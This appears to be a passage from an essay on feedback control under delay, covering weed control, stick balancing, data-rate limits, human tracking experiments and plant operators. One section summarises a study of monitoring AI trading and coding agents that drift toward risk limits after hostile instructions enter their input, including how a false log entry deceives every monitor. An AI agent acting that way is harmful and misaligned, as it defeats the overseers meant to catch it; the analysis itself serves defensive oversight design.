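If $k$ is smaller than $a$, the corrections can't keep up with growth. If $k$ is too large, the late corrections overshoot, and each swing is bigger than the one before. With a delay of seven days, any $k$ between about 7 and 18 percent a day works, so the managers can be quite imprecise. With a delay of fourteen days, $k$ has to lie between 6.93 and 7.25 percent. If the delay is a few hours longer, the two bounds meet and no value of $k$ works.

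A short calculation shows where they meet. Take the gentlest correction that could work, with $k$ just above $a$, so that the deviation changes slowly. Its value $T$ days ago is then roughly its present value minus $T$ times its rate of change. Putting this into the equation gives

$$(1-kT)\,\dot{x} \approx -(k-a)\,x$$

The deviation shrinks only if $kT$ is below 1. Since $k$ has to exceed $a$, this requires $aT < 1$, or

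$$T < \frac{D}{\ln 2} \approx 1.44\,D$$

For the lake, the limit on the delay is 14.4 days. If the survey, the meeting and the new orders together take thirty days, no proportional rule can hold the weed at 50 hectares. Halving the delay to fifteen days would still not be enough.

### Prediction and its price

The managers can do better by forecasting the excess than by reacting to an outdated survey, because they know how fast the weed grows and what cuts they have already ordered. If the delay is thirty days, in which the weed doubles three times, they can multiply the surveyed excess by eight, subtract the effect of those cuts, and base the next order on the result. This works with any delay if the survey and the growth rate are exact.

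But the forecast also multiplies mistakes. If the survey is wrong by one hectare, the forecast is wrong by eight. If the weed doubles every nine days rather than ten, it grows tenfold in thirty days, and the managers' forecast will be about a fifth too low.

Better forecasting methods cannot remove this sensitivity. Leong and Doyle (2016), in *Understanding Robust Control Theory Via Stick Balancing*, prove a lower bound on it for a person who balances a stick on a palm. The bound concerns measurement errors that rise and fall as a steady wave. At some frequency of that wave, the swings of the process itself are at least $A_{\text{peak}}$ times as large as the measurement error, where

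$$A_{\text{peak}} \ge e^{aT} = 2^{T/D}$$

The lake also illustrates the main idea of the proof. If a survey error grows at the weed's own rate and always exactly cancels the true excess, the survey reads 50 hectares every time, the managers do nothing, and the excess doubles every ten days. For this one pattern, the true excess is exactly as large as the survey error, whatever the managers' method. But the managers work from information thirty days old, and a quantity growing at this rate was one-eighth as large thirty days ago, so the rest of the loop must multiply by eight. A standard theorem then guarantees that the loop magnifies some steady wave at least eightfold.

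Leong and Doyle take 0.3 seconds as a typical delay for a person balancing a stick. By their formula, the tilt of a 1.5-metre pole doubles in about 0.22 seconds, so the smallest possible peak amplification is 2.6. The tilt of a light 30-centimetre ruler doubles every 0.1 seconds. The delay then spans three doublings, as it does for the lake's managers, so the smallest possible peak amplification is again about 8. Shorter sticks are harder to balance, as anyone can confirm with an extendable pointer.

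Where the person looks also makes a large difference. Some swings barely show low on the stick, because the hand's movement and the stick's tilt cancel there. If the person watches a point 10 centimetres up the ruler instead of 20, the minimum rises nearly sixfold. Institutions can face a similar problem when they watch an indicator that initially worsens under a good policy. For example, a campaign against a crime that few victims report may at first raise the number of reports.

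Amplification of 8 also leaves little room for error in the model. Engineers measure this error as the relative difference between a process's real response to a wave and the modelled response. At a peak amplification of 8, an error of one-eighth, or 12.5 percent, is enough to destabilise the loop if it occurs at the worst frequency with the worst timing. Most errors of that size will do less harm, but few forecasters of social processes would claim to know the responses to within 12.5 percent at every frequency.

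If the managers filter the survey to ignore rapid changes that look like noise, they can reduce amplification in one range of frequencies, but it rises in another. Control engineers call this the waterbed effect. Leong and Doyle explain it by showing that a weighted average of the logarithm of the amplification, taken over all frequencies, cannot fall below the logarithm of $2^{T/D}$.

Leong and Doyle's claim that their limit holds regardless of how the brain makes its decisions is a little too broad. *How Are Learned Perception-Based Controllers Impacted by the Limits of Robust Control?* (2021), which also works with stick balancing, states a version of the theorem and notes that it covers linear processes with one input and one output under linear controllers. People and committees are not linear, so that version does not cover them.

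A cruder argument avoids the restriction. Suppose two lakes differ by one hectare, too little for the survey to detect. Managers who see identical surveys will give identical orders for both lakes for the next thirty days, whatever method they follow. By then the lakes differ by eight hectares. The factor of $2^{T/D}$ therefore limits every controller's accuracy, though not in the exact form of the theorem.

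### Limited power to act

The amplification limit does not depend on strength. By Leong and Doyle's formula, a 20-kilogram gym bar is no harder to balance than a light stick, although the bar soon tires the arm.

At the lake, strength matters a great deal. The crew can cut at most 7 hectares a day, or 3.5 more than the standing cut. This matches the growth of an excess of about 50 hectares. Beyond that size the excess keeps growing with every boat at work. With a thirty-day delay, the excess must therefore be below 50/8, or about 6 hectares, in the survey that triggers the response. In general, if $x_{\max}$ is the largest recoverable deviation, the managers have to respond to one no larger than

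$$x_{\text{caught}} = \frac{x_{\max}}{2^{T/D}}$$

With a sixty-day delay, the figure is 0.8 hectares, which the survey might not detect. If the managers double the crew's spare capacity, they gain only ten days, or one doubling time.

Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, derive a related condition for AI agents that trade, write code or answer customers. The two work at the Federal Reserve and describe their text as preliminary and not an official view. In their model an agent has a level of risk, such as its borrowing relative to a limit. Normally the level fluctuates and returns to its usual value. If the agent starts to misbehave, perhaps because someone has slipped hostile instructions into its input, the level drifts towards the limit at a constant speed. Monitors take noisy readings at intervals, and once they have enough evidence, a controller stops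 the drift. In words, the condition is

$$\text{expected detection time} + \text{reaction time} < \text{escape time}$$

The escape time is the distance to the limit divided by the speed of the drift. Detection takes half a sampling interval on average, plus the time for enough further readings to be confident of the drift. In Nagaraj and Lee's trading example, the monitors take a reading every 0.1 seconds and need about 35 readings, so detection takes 3.5 seconds. Reaction takes 0.05 seconds and escape takes 20 seconds, so the controller acts when the agent has drifted less than a fifth of the way to its limit. With one reading every 30 seconds, detection would take more than 15 minutes, and the agent would pass its limit long before then.

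Adding monitors helps less than one might expect, because a false entry in a shared log deceives every monitor that reads it. A controller also has to meet the condition with some margin, because random fluctuations in the risk level put the chance of an escape above one half when the two sides of the condition are equal.

Constant drift is a milder assumption than doubling. Under constant drift, the trading firm can double the time it has, from 20 seconds to 40, by doubling its margin. At the lake, doubling the permissible excess adds only ten days, whatever its current size. Nagaraj and Lee's formula would therefore be too optimistic for a failure that grows faster as it gets larger. They also assume that the controller stops the drift completely once it acts, though they admit that real interventions are weaker and slower. Their numbers are illustrative, and they say the main open problem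 is measuring the real ones.

Their better-known claim will probably be the one about irreversible events, such as a payment that leaves the bank or a deleted database. They treat the event as instantaneous and assume that it arrives at random with a fixed hazard $h$ per unit of time. The probability that it happens within a period $H$ is

$$1 - e^{-hH}$$

With a hazard of one in a thousand per day, the risk comes to 31 percent over a year. The formula does not include the number or speed of the monitors. Nagaraj and Lee conclude that the only way to lower the risk is to make the dangerous action unavailable to the agent beforehand. This would explain why trading firms enforce a hard limit on the size of an order before it goes out, instead of looking for oversized trades afterwards.

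The conclusion follows almost directly from the assumption that nothing the controller does while the agent is running affects the hazard, as Nagaraj and Lee acknowledge. Their simulation draws the time of the catastrophe without reference to the monitors, so its agreement with the formula adds no evidence. The assumption is also hard to reconcile with another part of their model, which lets a controller revoke some of the agent's permissions at runtime. If an agent makes suspicious preparations for an hour before it sends a payment, a monitor that notices them can revoke its permission to pay, which lowers the hazard. The result is convincing for irreversible acts without warning signs. Nagaraj and Lee accept that a fast enough controller can intervene when an act takes time to complete, and they recommend adding settlement delays or confirmation steps to create that time.

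### One bit per doubling

Besides arriving in time, a correction has to be about the right thing, and that takes information. Control theorists have worked out how much.

Suppose the managers know only that the area of weed in the lake is within 8 hectares of the target, a range of 16 hectares. If they learn nothing for ten days, the range doubles to 32. One reliable answer about whether there is too much weed or too little cuts it back to 16. If they get less than one such answer per doubling, their uncertainty grows without limit and the weed eventually grows out of control.

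This is the data-rate theorem in its simplest form. For a linear process the requirement is

$$R > \sum_i \log_2 |\lambda_i|$$

where $R$ is the number of bits per time step that reach the controller and $\lambda_i$ is the factor by which each unstable mode grows in one step. A mode is an independent pattern of deviation. Two separate bays, each able to have too much weed while the other has too little, would count as two. If the time step is one doubling, each $\lambda_i$ is 2 and each mode needs one bit. *Invariance Properties of Controlled Stochastic Nonlinear Systems under Information Constraints* (2019) credits Nair and Evans, along with Sahai and Mitter, with versions for processes subject to random disturbances. It also describes an extension to nonlinear processes near an equilibrium, where the same sum applies to the linear approximation.

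*Stabilizing a system with an unbounded random gain* (2018) gives a time-varying strategy that needs only a finite number of bits to stabilise even a process whose growth factor varies at random without an upper bound.

The bits must be reliable in a stronger sense than usual. If a clerk misreads one survey and nobody notices, the resulting error is eight times larger a month later. The chance that an old mistake is still uncorrected must therefore fall quickly with its age. Sahai and Mitter made this precise in *The necessity and sufficiency of anytime capacity for stabilization*. Part I shows that over many ordinary noisy channels, where no message is ever certain to be correct, the chance of a large deviation falls at best as a power of its size, so extreme deviations remain much more common than under a bell curve. Part II proves that each unstable mode needs its own reliable stream of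 messages.

The neuroscientists Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister have estimated that human thought runs at about ten bits per second. In the ten days that the lake's weed takes to double, a person working at that rate would process 8.6 million bits, while the theorem requires slightly more than one. Even a process with a thousand unstable modes, each doubling every ten days, would use only about a ten-thousandth of one person's capacity. The estimate could support the bandwidth argument for a much faster process. The 30-centimetre ruler's tilt doubles every tenth of a second, so keeping it upright takes at least ten bits per second.

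In slow social processes, delay limits control much more than the speed of thought does. The managers with a thirty-day delay can't hold the lake steady by proportional correction, and thinking a thousand times faster wouldn't help them if the survey and the meeting still took a month. The figure of ten bits per second for human thought is therefore no reason to doubt that people can steer an economy or a health service.

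A controller can still lack the information it needs, because the theorem counts only bits about the deviation itself. A ministry may receive ten thousand pages a week yet learn nothing reliable about what is going wrong. The theorem also assumes that whoever sends the bits knows what to report. It guarantees only that the deviation stays bounded, and when the data rate is close to the minimum, the bound can be enormous.

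Delay makes this scarcity worse. To know the weed's area to within 2 hectares after three doublings, the managers have to start from a survey that is accurate to a quarter of a hectare. The extra accuracy amounts to only three more binary digits, which the managers could take in with almost no thought, but the survey office might have to do much more flying to obtain them.

### Growth that does not feed on itself

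Everything so far concerns a deviation that causes its own growth. Delay has a different effect when the growth has outside causes, as it does for many things that institutions struggle to keep up with.

If an office's maps are always thirty days out of date and builders add ten kilometres of road a day, the maps always lack 300 kilometres. Doubling the delay to sixty days doubles the shortfall to 600 kilometres, whereas at the lake the same change raises the minimum amplification from 8 to 64. If the road network instead doubled every ten days, which is unrealistically fast, maps with a thirty-day delay would show only an eighth of it. That proportion would stay the same for as long as the boom lasted. The map office has a lag rather than an instability because the roads missing from its maps do not cause anyone to build more.

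A lag can do as much harm as an instability, for example when an ambulance takes the wrong road because its map is out of date. But a lag is easier to remedy. The map office can ask builders for their plans and print next month's roads in advance, and a mistake in the forecast affects only the next map. A rulebook that trails AI models by a year has the same kind of lag, as long as the missing rules don't speed up AI development.

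The distinction is easy to miss because both kinds of process can produce the same curve. If a harm doubles every ten days, telling whether the existing harm causes the new harm requires knowing what happens after someone removes part of it. Removing a quarter of the lake's weed reduces each day's growth by a quarter, whereas mapping half the missing roads has no effect on how many are built tomorrow.

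A delayed controller can also make a stable process unstable by correcting too hard, as the fishery regulator in the first section could.

### A delayed institution and a population that responds

Itkin (2026), in *Delayed Repression and Emergent Instability in Adaptive Multi-Agent Systems*, finds the same danger in a model of rule-breaking. In the mathematical part, a population divides its behaviour between conforming and "radical", and radical behaviour pays better unless the institution punishes it. The institution becomes more likely to punish as the radical share rises, but it acts on a share that is $\Delta$ time units old. Without delay, the population settles at the share where punishment exactly cancels the benefit. Near that point, a small deviation $u$ obeys

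$$\dot{u}(t) = -b\,u(t-\Delta)$$

where $b$ combines the severity of punishment with how sharply the institution responds. This is the loop of the crossover relation, with $b$ in place of the crossover frequency, so the same limit applies: $b\Delta$ has to stay below $\pi/2$. The deviation has no growth of its own, so all of the instability comes from the delayed punishment. Beyond the limit the share swings up and down, but Itkin proves that just past it the swings start small and stay bounded. Doubling the sharpness of the response roughly halves the delay that the system can bear. An institution that tolerates everything up to a threshold and then cracks down therefore has less time to react than one that tightens gradually.

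Itkin then simulated 240 agents in six loosely connected communities for 500 steps, with 50 runs for each condition. Each agent could be loyal, moderate or radical. Some agents ignored the institution and chose at random with fixed odds. "Reactive" agents became more radical as soon as the institution's alarm was low. Others used Q-learning, a simple method that keeps updating an estimate of what each action is worth in each situation, based on the agent's own rewards and punishments. Itkin counted a run as a "runaway" if the radical share rose above 40 percent at any point in the second half. That term is too strong, because the average radical share in that half never exceeded 30 percent.

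| Institution's delay (steps) | Runaways, fixed odds | Runaways, reactive | Runaways, learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 10% |
| 4 | 0% | 80% | 18% |
| 8 | 0% | 96% | 32% |
| 14 | 0% | 96% | 50% |
| 20 | 0% | 96% | 66% |

In the reactive population, 90 percent of runs were stable at a delay of two steps, but 62 percent ran away at three. Agents with fixed odds were immune because their behaviour did not depend on the institution, so there was no feedback loop to destabilise. The learners were much less sensitive to the delay than the reactive agents, though one might have expected them to exploit it best. Itkin attributes this to the learners remembering past punishment and not rushing to use every quiet spell.

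Learning only partly protected against the effects of delay. At a delay of 20 steps, two-thirds of the learners' runs were still runaways, and with no delay the learners were less stable than the reactive agents. Itkin's learners also choose at random 8 percent of the time, and he names this randomness as one of the things that dampen the swings, so memory may not be the only reason they did better under delay. The exact rates depend on the threshold he uses to define a runaway. For reactive agents at a delay of 20, the share of runaways falls from 100 percent with a threshold of 30 percent to 64 percent with a threshold of 50 percent, although the order of the three populations stays the same.

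Itkin also let the institution learn how hard to punish, while still giving it only old information. Runaways among learning agents fell from 32 to 20 percent, and runs with milder swings rose from 32 to 40 percent. With 50 runs per condition, these changes could be due to chance, as Itkin notes. They do fit what the limits on delay would lead us to expect, since learning how hard to punish doesn't make the institution's information more current.

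### Fast loops inside slow ones

Besides speeding up meetings and improving forecasts, the lake's managers can let each boat's crew measure the weed in its own part of the lake every morning and cut more where it is too thick. If this local loop takes two days, a fifth of the weed's doubling time, proportional correction works comfortably and the minimum amplification is only 1.15. The managers still meet once a month, but now they decide how much weed each part of the lake should have. The crews correct deviations that would otherwise double three times before the managers could act.

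In cascade control, a slow outer loop sets targets for faster inner loops. In a chemical plant, for example, the controller that regulates a tank's temperature usually sets a target for the steam flow, and a faster controller moves the steam valve to keep the flow there. The inner loop has to be several times faster than the outer one so that it settles before the outer loop responds to the result. If their speeds are similar, the outer loop keeps changing targets that the inner loop has not yet reached, and the two loops can oscillate.

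People control their own bodies in layers too. Nakahira and colleagues studied this in 2021 with a driving game modelled on mountain biking, in which players had to absorb bumps while following a winding trail. In their account, a fast but inaccurate reflex handles the bumps, and a slow but accurate planning loop handles the trail. Together the layers are fast and accurate, though no single component is both. The errors from the bumps and the trail were additive, which suggests that the loops hardly disturbed each other.

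The design relies on that independence. The economist and psychologist Herbert Simon called a system "nearly decomposable" if the interactions within its parts are strong and fast while those between the parts are weak and slow. In the short run each part behaves almost as if it were alone, and in the long run it responds to the others only in aggregate. A manager can supervise such parts through a few summary figures. Simon thought that many complex systems, including organisations, have this structure.

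A cascade can fail when work in one part of the system affects another. Suppose that cutting weed releases fragments that drift across the lake and take root. If each hectare cut in one part starts 0.3 hectares elsewhere, the crews have to cut about 43 percent more to get the same net reduction. If it starts more than one hectare, every crew can keep cutting while the total grows, and each crew's own records will show that it responded correctly. Only someone who compares the parts can see the problem, and the managers do that once a month.

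The crews may also run out of capacity. Once every boat is cutting at full speed, a lower target from the managers has no effect. The weed again grows unchecked, and any remedy, such as hiring more boats, has to go through the thirty-day loop with its factor of eight.

A deviation that the inner loops do not measure is harder to notice. Suppose a toxic alga begins to spread under the weed, also doubling every ten days, and only the laboratory tests in the monthly survey can detect it. The crews keep the weed at exactly 50 hectares, but their inner loops do nothing to control the alga. The managers have to catch it while it is one-eighth the size of the largest outbreak they could still stop.

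## What tracking experiments establish, and where the fit ends

Before the Second World War, some engineers thought that mathematics could not usefully describe a pilot. McRuer and Krendel quote an aeronautical report by W. Crowley and Sylvia Skan, who argued that a pilot who handles one aircraft according to certain laws will change them, perhaps without noticing, in the next. Measurements from one aircraft would then be little help in predicting how the pilot would fly another.

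Crowley and Skan were right that pilots change in this way. Later researchers found that the change follows a pattern called the crossover relation, but that this pattern does not hold in many ordinary kinds of steering.

### Who steered, and what

The electrical engineer Arnold Tustin pioneered the measurements in wartime England, using men aiming a power-driven gun. Engineers already had a good theory of linear automatic controllers, and Tustin hoped the gunners' responses would be close enough to linear for it to apply to them too. He introduced the describing function and the remnant for this purpose.

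The standard figures, such as a crossover frequency of 4.75 radians per second and a delay of 0.18 seconds for a rate process, come from *Human Pilot Dynamics in Compensatory Systems* (1965). McRuer, Graham and colleagues ran its experiments for the US Air Force to validate the existing quasi-linear model and make it more precise. They moved the target according to a sum of ten sine waves, which looks random to the person at the stick although the experimenters know it exactly. They used idealised processes, chosen to draw out the widest possible range of behaviour. For a mildly unstable process they found a delay of 0.13 seconds, nearly twice what McRuer and Krendel got by matching one pilot's traces by eye.

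The subjects in these tracking experiments were pilots, or men with good coordination and long practice on simulators. McRuer and Krendel note that the experiments usually had few subjects, so researchers had to control the conditions tightly instead of averaging over many people.

By 1974 the two could compare nineteen sets of experiments, some of them in flight, in which people had used sticks, wheels, pedals and a pencil-like stylus. They found a "remarkable consistency" between laboratories in the results from the preceding ten years. Where results differed, the target's motion or the stick usually explained why. This agreement is the best evidence for the crossover relation, though the relation fits the size of the operator's response better than its timing.

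The agreement holds only when conditions match. The operators' delay shrank by about 0.08 seconds for each extra radian per second in the target's highest frequency, mostly because they tensed their muscles. In a cockpit that rotated with the simulated aircraft, operators could feel the motion as well as see it. Feeling the motion had about the same effect as cutting the delay by 0.1 to 0.2 seconds, and it raised the crossover frequency by 0.5 to 1.5 radians per second.

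### What the remnant is evidence of

The ten sine waves also let experimenters measure the remnant. An operator who responded linearly and never varied would move the stick only at those ten frequencies, so any movement at other frequencies belongs to the remnant.

How much of the output the linear part explains depends on the range of frequencies measured. Suppose that the linear part has 80 units of power, 8 at each test frequency, and that the remnant has 20 units spread evenly from 0 to 5 cycles per second. Over the whole output, the linear part explains 80 percent of the power. In a window 0.05 cycles per second wide around one test frequency, it explains almost 98 percent, and in a narrower window it explains even more. McRuer and Krendel warn that this measure of correlation approaches 1 as the window narrows, whatever the size of the remnant. A claim that a linear model explains 98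 percent of someone's behaviour therefore means little unless it covers the whole output.

The pattern of the remnant also gives clues about what sort of controller the operator is. An operator who looked at the screen at fixed intervals, or who responded in a fixed but nonlinear way, would add movement at a few sharp extra frequencies. One whose habits drifted at random could spread the extra movement over all frequencies. In the first two cases, the correlation at the test frequencies would still be perfect, so a perfect correlation can't establish that a person responds linearly, or even continuously. If the experimenter uses ordinary noise as the target instead of a few sine waves, most of these clues disappear, because every controller except a strictly linear one then produces a spread-out remnant.

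When the input is weak, an analyst can get the same false fit as at the lake, where the managers' own erratic orders led the analyst to measure the inverse of the process. McRuer and Krendel, writing about laboratories where experimenters choose the input, call this perhaps the most common pitfall in practice.

According to Mulder and colleagues, most modellers leave the remnant out. This is reasonable for an engineer comparing two cockpit designs, who needs only the part of the motion that follows the target. It is riskier for someone who wants to know whether the output will stay within safe bounds, because the process responds to the whole stick movement, including the remnant. A rate process smooths out the operator's small random movements, while a process that copies the stick passes them on.

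### Pulses and thresholds

Operators are most visibly nonlinear when they control an acceleration process. If the target's motion follows a bell curve, a linear controller's output does too. The operators' stick movements followed a bell curve with a rate process, but with an acceleration process their distribution had two humps. The stick spent much of its time to one side or the other, and the traces looked like separate pulses.

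The fitted crossover frequency of 3.25 radians per second for this process is still useful, because even a controller with only two commands, like the lake managers who either cut at full speed or stopped, has a describing function. It roughly predicts how well the operator keeps the error small, but not how the hand moves from one moment to the next.

People also ignore small errors. McRuer and Krendel add one threshold to the model for very small signals and another for tasks that don't demand full attention, where the operator could see the error but ignores it. Both thresholds lower the crossover frequency.

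*Intermittent Control in Man and Machine* (2014) cites several experiments as evidence that human control is event-driven, meaning that a person acts when the error passes a threshold. If large disturbances keep pushing the error past that threshold, the person corrects as often as they can, and the corrections look as if they were timed by a clock. When disturbances are small, the same person waits. A model fitted to a laboratory run with large disturbances would therefore predict too many corrections in calmer conditions.

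### Targets that are too fast, and targets that repeat

Operators work harder as the target speeds up, but when its highest frequency reaches about 80 percent of the usual crossover frequency, they start to correct much less.

With a crossover frequency of 4.75 radians per second and a delay of 0.18 seconds, the crossover relation implies that corrections reduce the error only for waves slower than about 0.6 cycles per second. At one cycle per second, the late corrections would leave an error more than twice as large as the target's swing, so the person would do better by not moving the stick.

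If the target repeats, people can generate its pattern instead of correcting errors. Rasmussen reports that the psychologist Richard Pew had people track a sine wave and found that they made this shift between 0.5 and 1 cycle per second. The frequency at which correction stops helping, 0.6 cycles per second, falls within this range. The match is loose because that threshold depends on the process and the person's delay, but it suggests that people switch methods at about the frequency where correction stops helping.

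McRuer and Krendel describe in more detail how tracking changes as the wave gets faster. Below about a tenth of a cycle per second, the wave is too slow to have a rhythm, and people only correct the error. Up to half a cycle per second, they respond to the target itself and use the error for fine adjustment. From there to about one cycle per second, they pick up the rhythm and use the error to stay in step. Closer to two, continuous correction would make them overshoot, so they check only now and then, and their timing wanders. From two cycles per second up to the muscles' limit of five to ten, they roughly imitate the wave and usually fall short in both speed and size.

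For part of this range, the person's movements barely lag behind the target, which would be impossible for someone who only reacted to errors with a delay of 0.18 seconds. In one demonstration, the experimenter hid the target, the output and the error, and the person kept producing much the same wave, though out of step with the original.

### From reacting to knowing

Krendel and McRuer proposed the three stages of tracking skill (compensatory, pursuit and precognitive) in 1960 and called the progression the successive organization of perception.

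In the pursuit stage, the ideal response to the target is the inverse of the process. For example, if the output moves half as far as the stick, the ideal response is to move the stick twice as far as the target. This requires the person to know how the process behaves. In experiments with a process whose output copies the stick's movement, people came close to the ideal for targets with frequency content below 4 radians per second, as if they were using the target's position and speed to predict where it would be 0.2 seconds later.

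The display does not by itself determine which stage a person is at. Mulder and colleagues point out that someone with a full view of the target may still react only to the error, because of inexperience or stress, or because the extra information doesn't help. Someone who sees only the error may still learn to anticipate a predictable target. The usual recordings are not enough for an observer to tell which kind of control the person is using.

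A person could respond to the target, the output and the error. Because the error is the target minus the output, no experiment can separate all three responses. Separating even two of them requires a second, independent disturbance. Without one, researchers must assume part of the answer. McRuer and Krendel describe a study that assumed people respond to errors in pursuit tracking just as they do in compensatory tracking. A later experiment with a second disturbance showed that this was nearly but not exactly right.

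The evidence for a fully precognitive stage is weaker. People track predictable targets better than unpredictable ones with the same frequencies, and sometimes with delays shorter than a normal reaction time. Mulder and colleagues consider most of this evidence thin, because very well-adapted error correction might produce much the same results. Their objection is weaker for the cases in which people kept tracking after the display went dark, although those involved only simple, repetitive patterns. A repeating target takes people outside the compensatory model whether they anticipate it fully or only in part.

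### When the process changes

To fit the standard model, researchers record a fully trained person for a long time under fixed conditions, which averages out any change in behaviour during the recording. With this method they can measure how someone controls a process before a fault, and how the same person controls the faulty process after enough practice, but not how that person responds in the seconds after the fault occurs.

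Those seconds are often why a person is there at all. *Objective evaluation of human manual control adaptation boundaries* calls pilots the "last line of defense" for flight safety and says no automatic system can match people's ability to adapt when a process changes. Mulder and colleagues say this adaptability is often the only reason designers of automated systems still keep a person in the loop. If so, the standard model is least informative about the work designers have left to people.

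Mulder and colleagues suggest that people may adapt by noticing that the process doesn't respond to the stick as they expect, then changing their method. In 2017 the group still listed as open questions how quickly people notice and whether they change back in the same way when the old conditions return. Even a sudden jump in the target requires a different model, and McRuer and Krendel use one with two modes of control.

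### Where the regularity comes from

The regularity in the tracking data seems to come from the task more than from the person. The best evidence is that pilots varied less where differences in their behavior did more harm to performance. McRuer and Krendel report that with a rate or acceleration process, the same pilot's response to slow waves differed a lot from run to run, and that pilots had consistent personal styles there. Around the crossover frequency, where mistakes reduce accuracy or stability, the variation was much smaller. It almost vanished with an unstable process, where any lapse lets the output diverge.

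This supports Rasmussen's remark that a model of well-adapted performance is mostly a model of the environment. He concluded that only tests of a model's limits and errors can validate it as a model of a person, and that success in imitating good performance does not.

In a tracking test called the critical task, the experimenter makes an unstable process gradually more unstable until the person loses control. The task leaves the person so little freedom in how to respond that the point where they lose control depends almost entirely on their delay. Laboratories have used it to measure the effects of alcohol, heat, fatigue and bed rest. Someone who corrects in proportion to the error with a delay of 0.13 seconds can, in theory, control a deviation that doubles about every 0.09 seconds, but no faster. The point where a person loses control is good evidence of how late they act, but much weaker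 evidence that they act linearly.

Rasmussen also argued that people seldom work by pure error correction, citing the flexibility of learned movements. A person can touch their nose from almost any arm position, and can reproduce the shape of a learned movement with another limb or at another scale. He took this to mean that people use their senses mainly to keep an internal map up to date. Behavior in the compensatory task is regular partly because the task removes the information people would normally use.

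If long practice produces the regularity, the amount of practice a controller can get matters. At a crossover frequency of 4.75 radians per second, a tracker goes through about 450 cycles of error and correction in ten minutes. The tracker sees the error at once, nobody disputes its size, and the process stays the same. A committee that learns the result of its decision once a year would need 450 years for as many cycles, and its members and task would change many times in that period. The tracking results therefore give no reason to expect the same regularity from a committee.

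Designers of military systems met a similar limit even when modelling individuals and crews rather than committees. *Applications of Human Performance Models to System Design* (McMillan, Beevis and colleagues, 1989) collected the models then available to NATO countries. For one person doing one task, modellers understood some mechanisms well enough to write equations for them. For one person doing several tasks, they mostly simulated completion times, accuracy and workload, because people had more freedom to choose how to work and nobody understood the mechanisms well. Models of whole crews relied even more on simulating outcomes rather than describing mechanisms.

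McRuer and Krendel estimate how difficult it is for a pilot to control several things at once by multiplying the spare capacity that each task leaves. Two tasks that each leave 60 percent would together leave 36 percent. The result measures how busy the pilot is but doesn't show which task the pilot will neglect.

### Wider models

Defenders of the control-theory approach accept most of these limits but reply that the models can be extended. Mulder, Pool and colleagues (2016), in *Fundamental issues in manual control cybernetics*, propose replacing the fixed linear model with one that stays linear at each moment while its parameters change with conditions. Such a model might describe a pilot whose delay and strength of response shift as the aircraft slows down. They say recent methods may make it possible for the first time to identify such changes from data.

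Research on preview, where people can see part of the target's future path, is more advanced. Mulder and colleagues had people track a target with either no preview or one second of it. They had to measure responses to the target and the output separately, and they derived the form of the model from the data. They found that people track mainly by aiming at a point on the path between 0.6 and 2 seconds ahead. Some also respond quickly to a nearer point, 0.1 to 0.9 seconds ahead, which helps with the fastest parts of the motion.

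In this model, a person first smooths the path ahead, then compares it with the present output and corrects the difference, which is an error that hasn't happened yet. The model includes the standard model of compensatory tracking as a special case, with no look-ahead and no smoothing. Its wider range matters because most driving involves a view of the road ahead. Mulder and colleagues say that the rules for predicting how people adjust to other processes and targets are still incomplete.

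However, adding parameters can make a model harder to test. Mulder and colleagues reject the well-known optimal control models of the human operator because these have too many parameters for any experiment to determine. A model whose parameters may all vary over time has the same problem, since it could fit almost any recording, including one of somebody moving the stick at random. The preview model avoids much of this problem because the experimenters controlled how much of the path people could see and compared the results. To build a similar model of a government office, a researcher would need to know what its staff could foresee at each point, and would need periods in which they could foresee more or less.

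## Studies of plant operators and the models built for them

People who run furnaces, paper mills and power stations usually have time to think before they act. They often know what the plant will do next, much as some trackers could see part of the target's path ahead. If the tracking models describe these operators well, the models are more likely to describe how people run a ministry.

### Four minutes and fifty yards

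The British psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1974), in *Analysis of verbal protocols from a process control task*, mentions a paper mill where a change to the first stages of paper-making appeared in the finished product four minutes later and 50 yards away. If the paper comes out one unit too thin and the operator adds one unit of pulp every minute until the reading improves, the operator will have made four corrections before the first one shows, and the paper will soon be three units too thick. An operator who knows the mill makes one correction and waits four minutes to see its effect.

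John Beishon did the mill study. Like Bainbridge, he had worked at Oxford in the early 1960s for the psychologist Edward Crossman. Crossman and another assistant, John Cooke, studied how practice affects people's control of systems that respond slowly. Cooke also had people talk while they worked. According to Bainbridge, their comments showed that they used a mental model of the system to predict what it would do.

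This is indirect evidence of feedforward, because a person may predict an error aloud and still not touch the control until the error appears.

Beishon later studied an operator who ran several baking ovens at once. He concluded that the operator kept a mental list of events and jobs for the next half-hour to an hour, and updated it with a special round of checks. By contrast, people given a preview in tracking tasks mostly aimed at a point no more than two seconds ahead.

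### Sharing power among five furnaces

Bainbridge's own subjects controlled the electricity supply to five steel furnaces. The electricity board limited how much the steelworks could use in each half-hour. Exceeding the limit brought heavy financial penalties, but using less meant making less steel. Each furnace went through a cycle of about five hours, and the furnaces were probably at different stages at any moment. Some stages took a lot of power, some took between a sixth and a third as much, and some took none. The controller could give a furnace only 0, 50, 75 or 100 percent of the power its stage required, and cutting the supply at certain stages spoiled the steel.

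Two displays showed how much power was being used. A controller could have treated the job as compensatory tracking and held these displays at the right value, but this would often have meant cutting power unnecessarily. Suppose the furnaces are allowed an average of 100 units a minute over a half-hour and are drawing 120. The displays show the same error whether or not a furnace is about to stop. If a furnace that draws 40 units will stop halfway through the half-hour, the total will be 80 for the rest of the period, the average will be 100, and the controller should do nothing. If no furnace is about to stop, a controller who notices the problem after ten minutes has to cut the total to 90 for the remaining twenty.

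Experienced operators and university students did the task on a computer simulation. They made only nine or ten control actions an hour, so Bainbridge could learn little by correlating their actions with the displays. She therefore asked them to think aloud and transcribed the recordings into what are called verbal protocols.

She divided the protocols into phrases of eleven types, such as a reading of current power use, a prediction about a furnace or a choice of action. She then grouped neighbouring phrases about the same thing into blocks. Where several blocks went through the same steps, she drew them as a single routine, like a subroutine in a computer program. About a dozen routines accounted for most of the phrases. The subjects said little about why they switched routines, so she looked by trial and error for the smallest set of variables that could explain the order of the routines.

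She found that the controller had two main activities. While power use was within acceptable limits, the controller reviewed the furnaces, noting what stage each had reached and what would come next. If a coming change would push the total too high, the controller chose a response in advance. When power use was outside the limits, the controller first looked for a coming change that would bring it back within them. If there was none, the controller used rules of priority to choose which furnace's power to cut.

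During this work, the controllers checked the power displays at the end of each step rather than continuously, and switched activity if the reading had changed. If a large change happened in the middle of a step, they might not mention it until later, and then they spoke as if they had only just noticed it. They seemed to monitor the displays continuously only after they had finished the review, while chatting with the experimenter.

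Outside interruptions did little harm. A controller could drink tea or say how much sugar they took, then go back to the same point in the routine. But when a change in power use made them switch activity, they started the new routine without referring to the old one.

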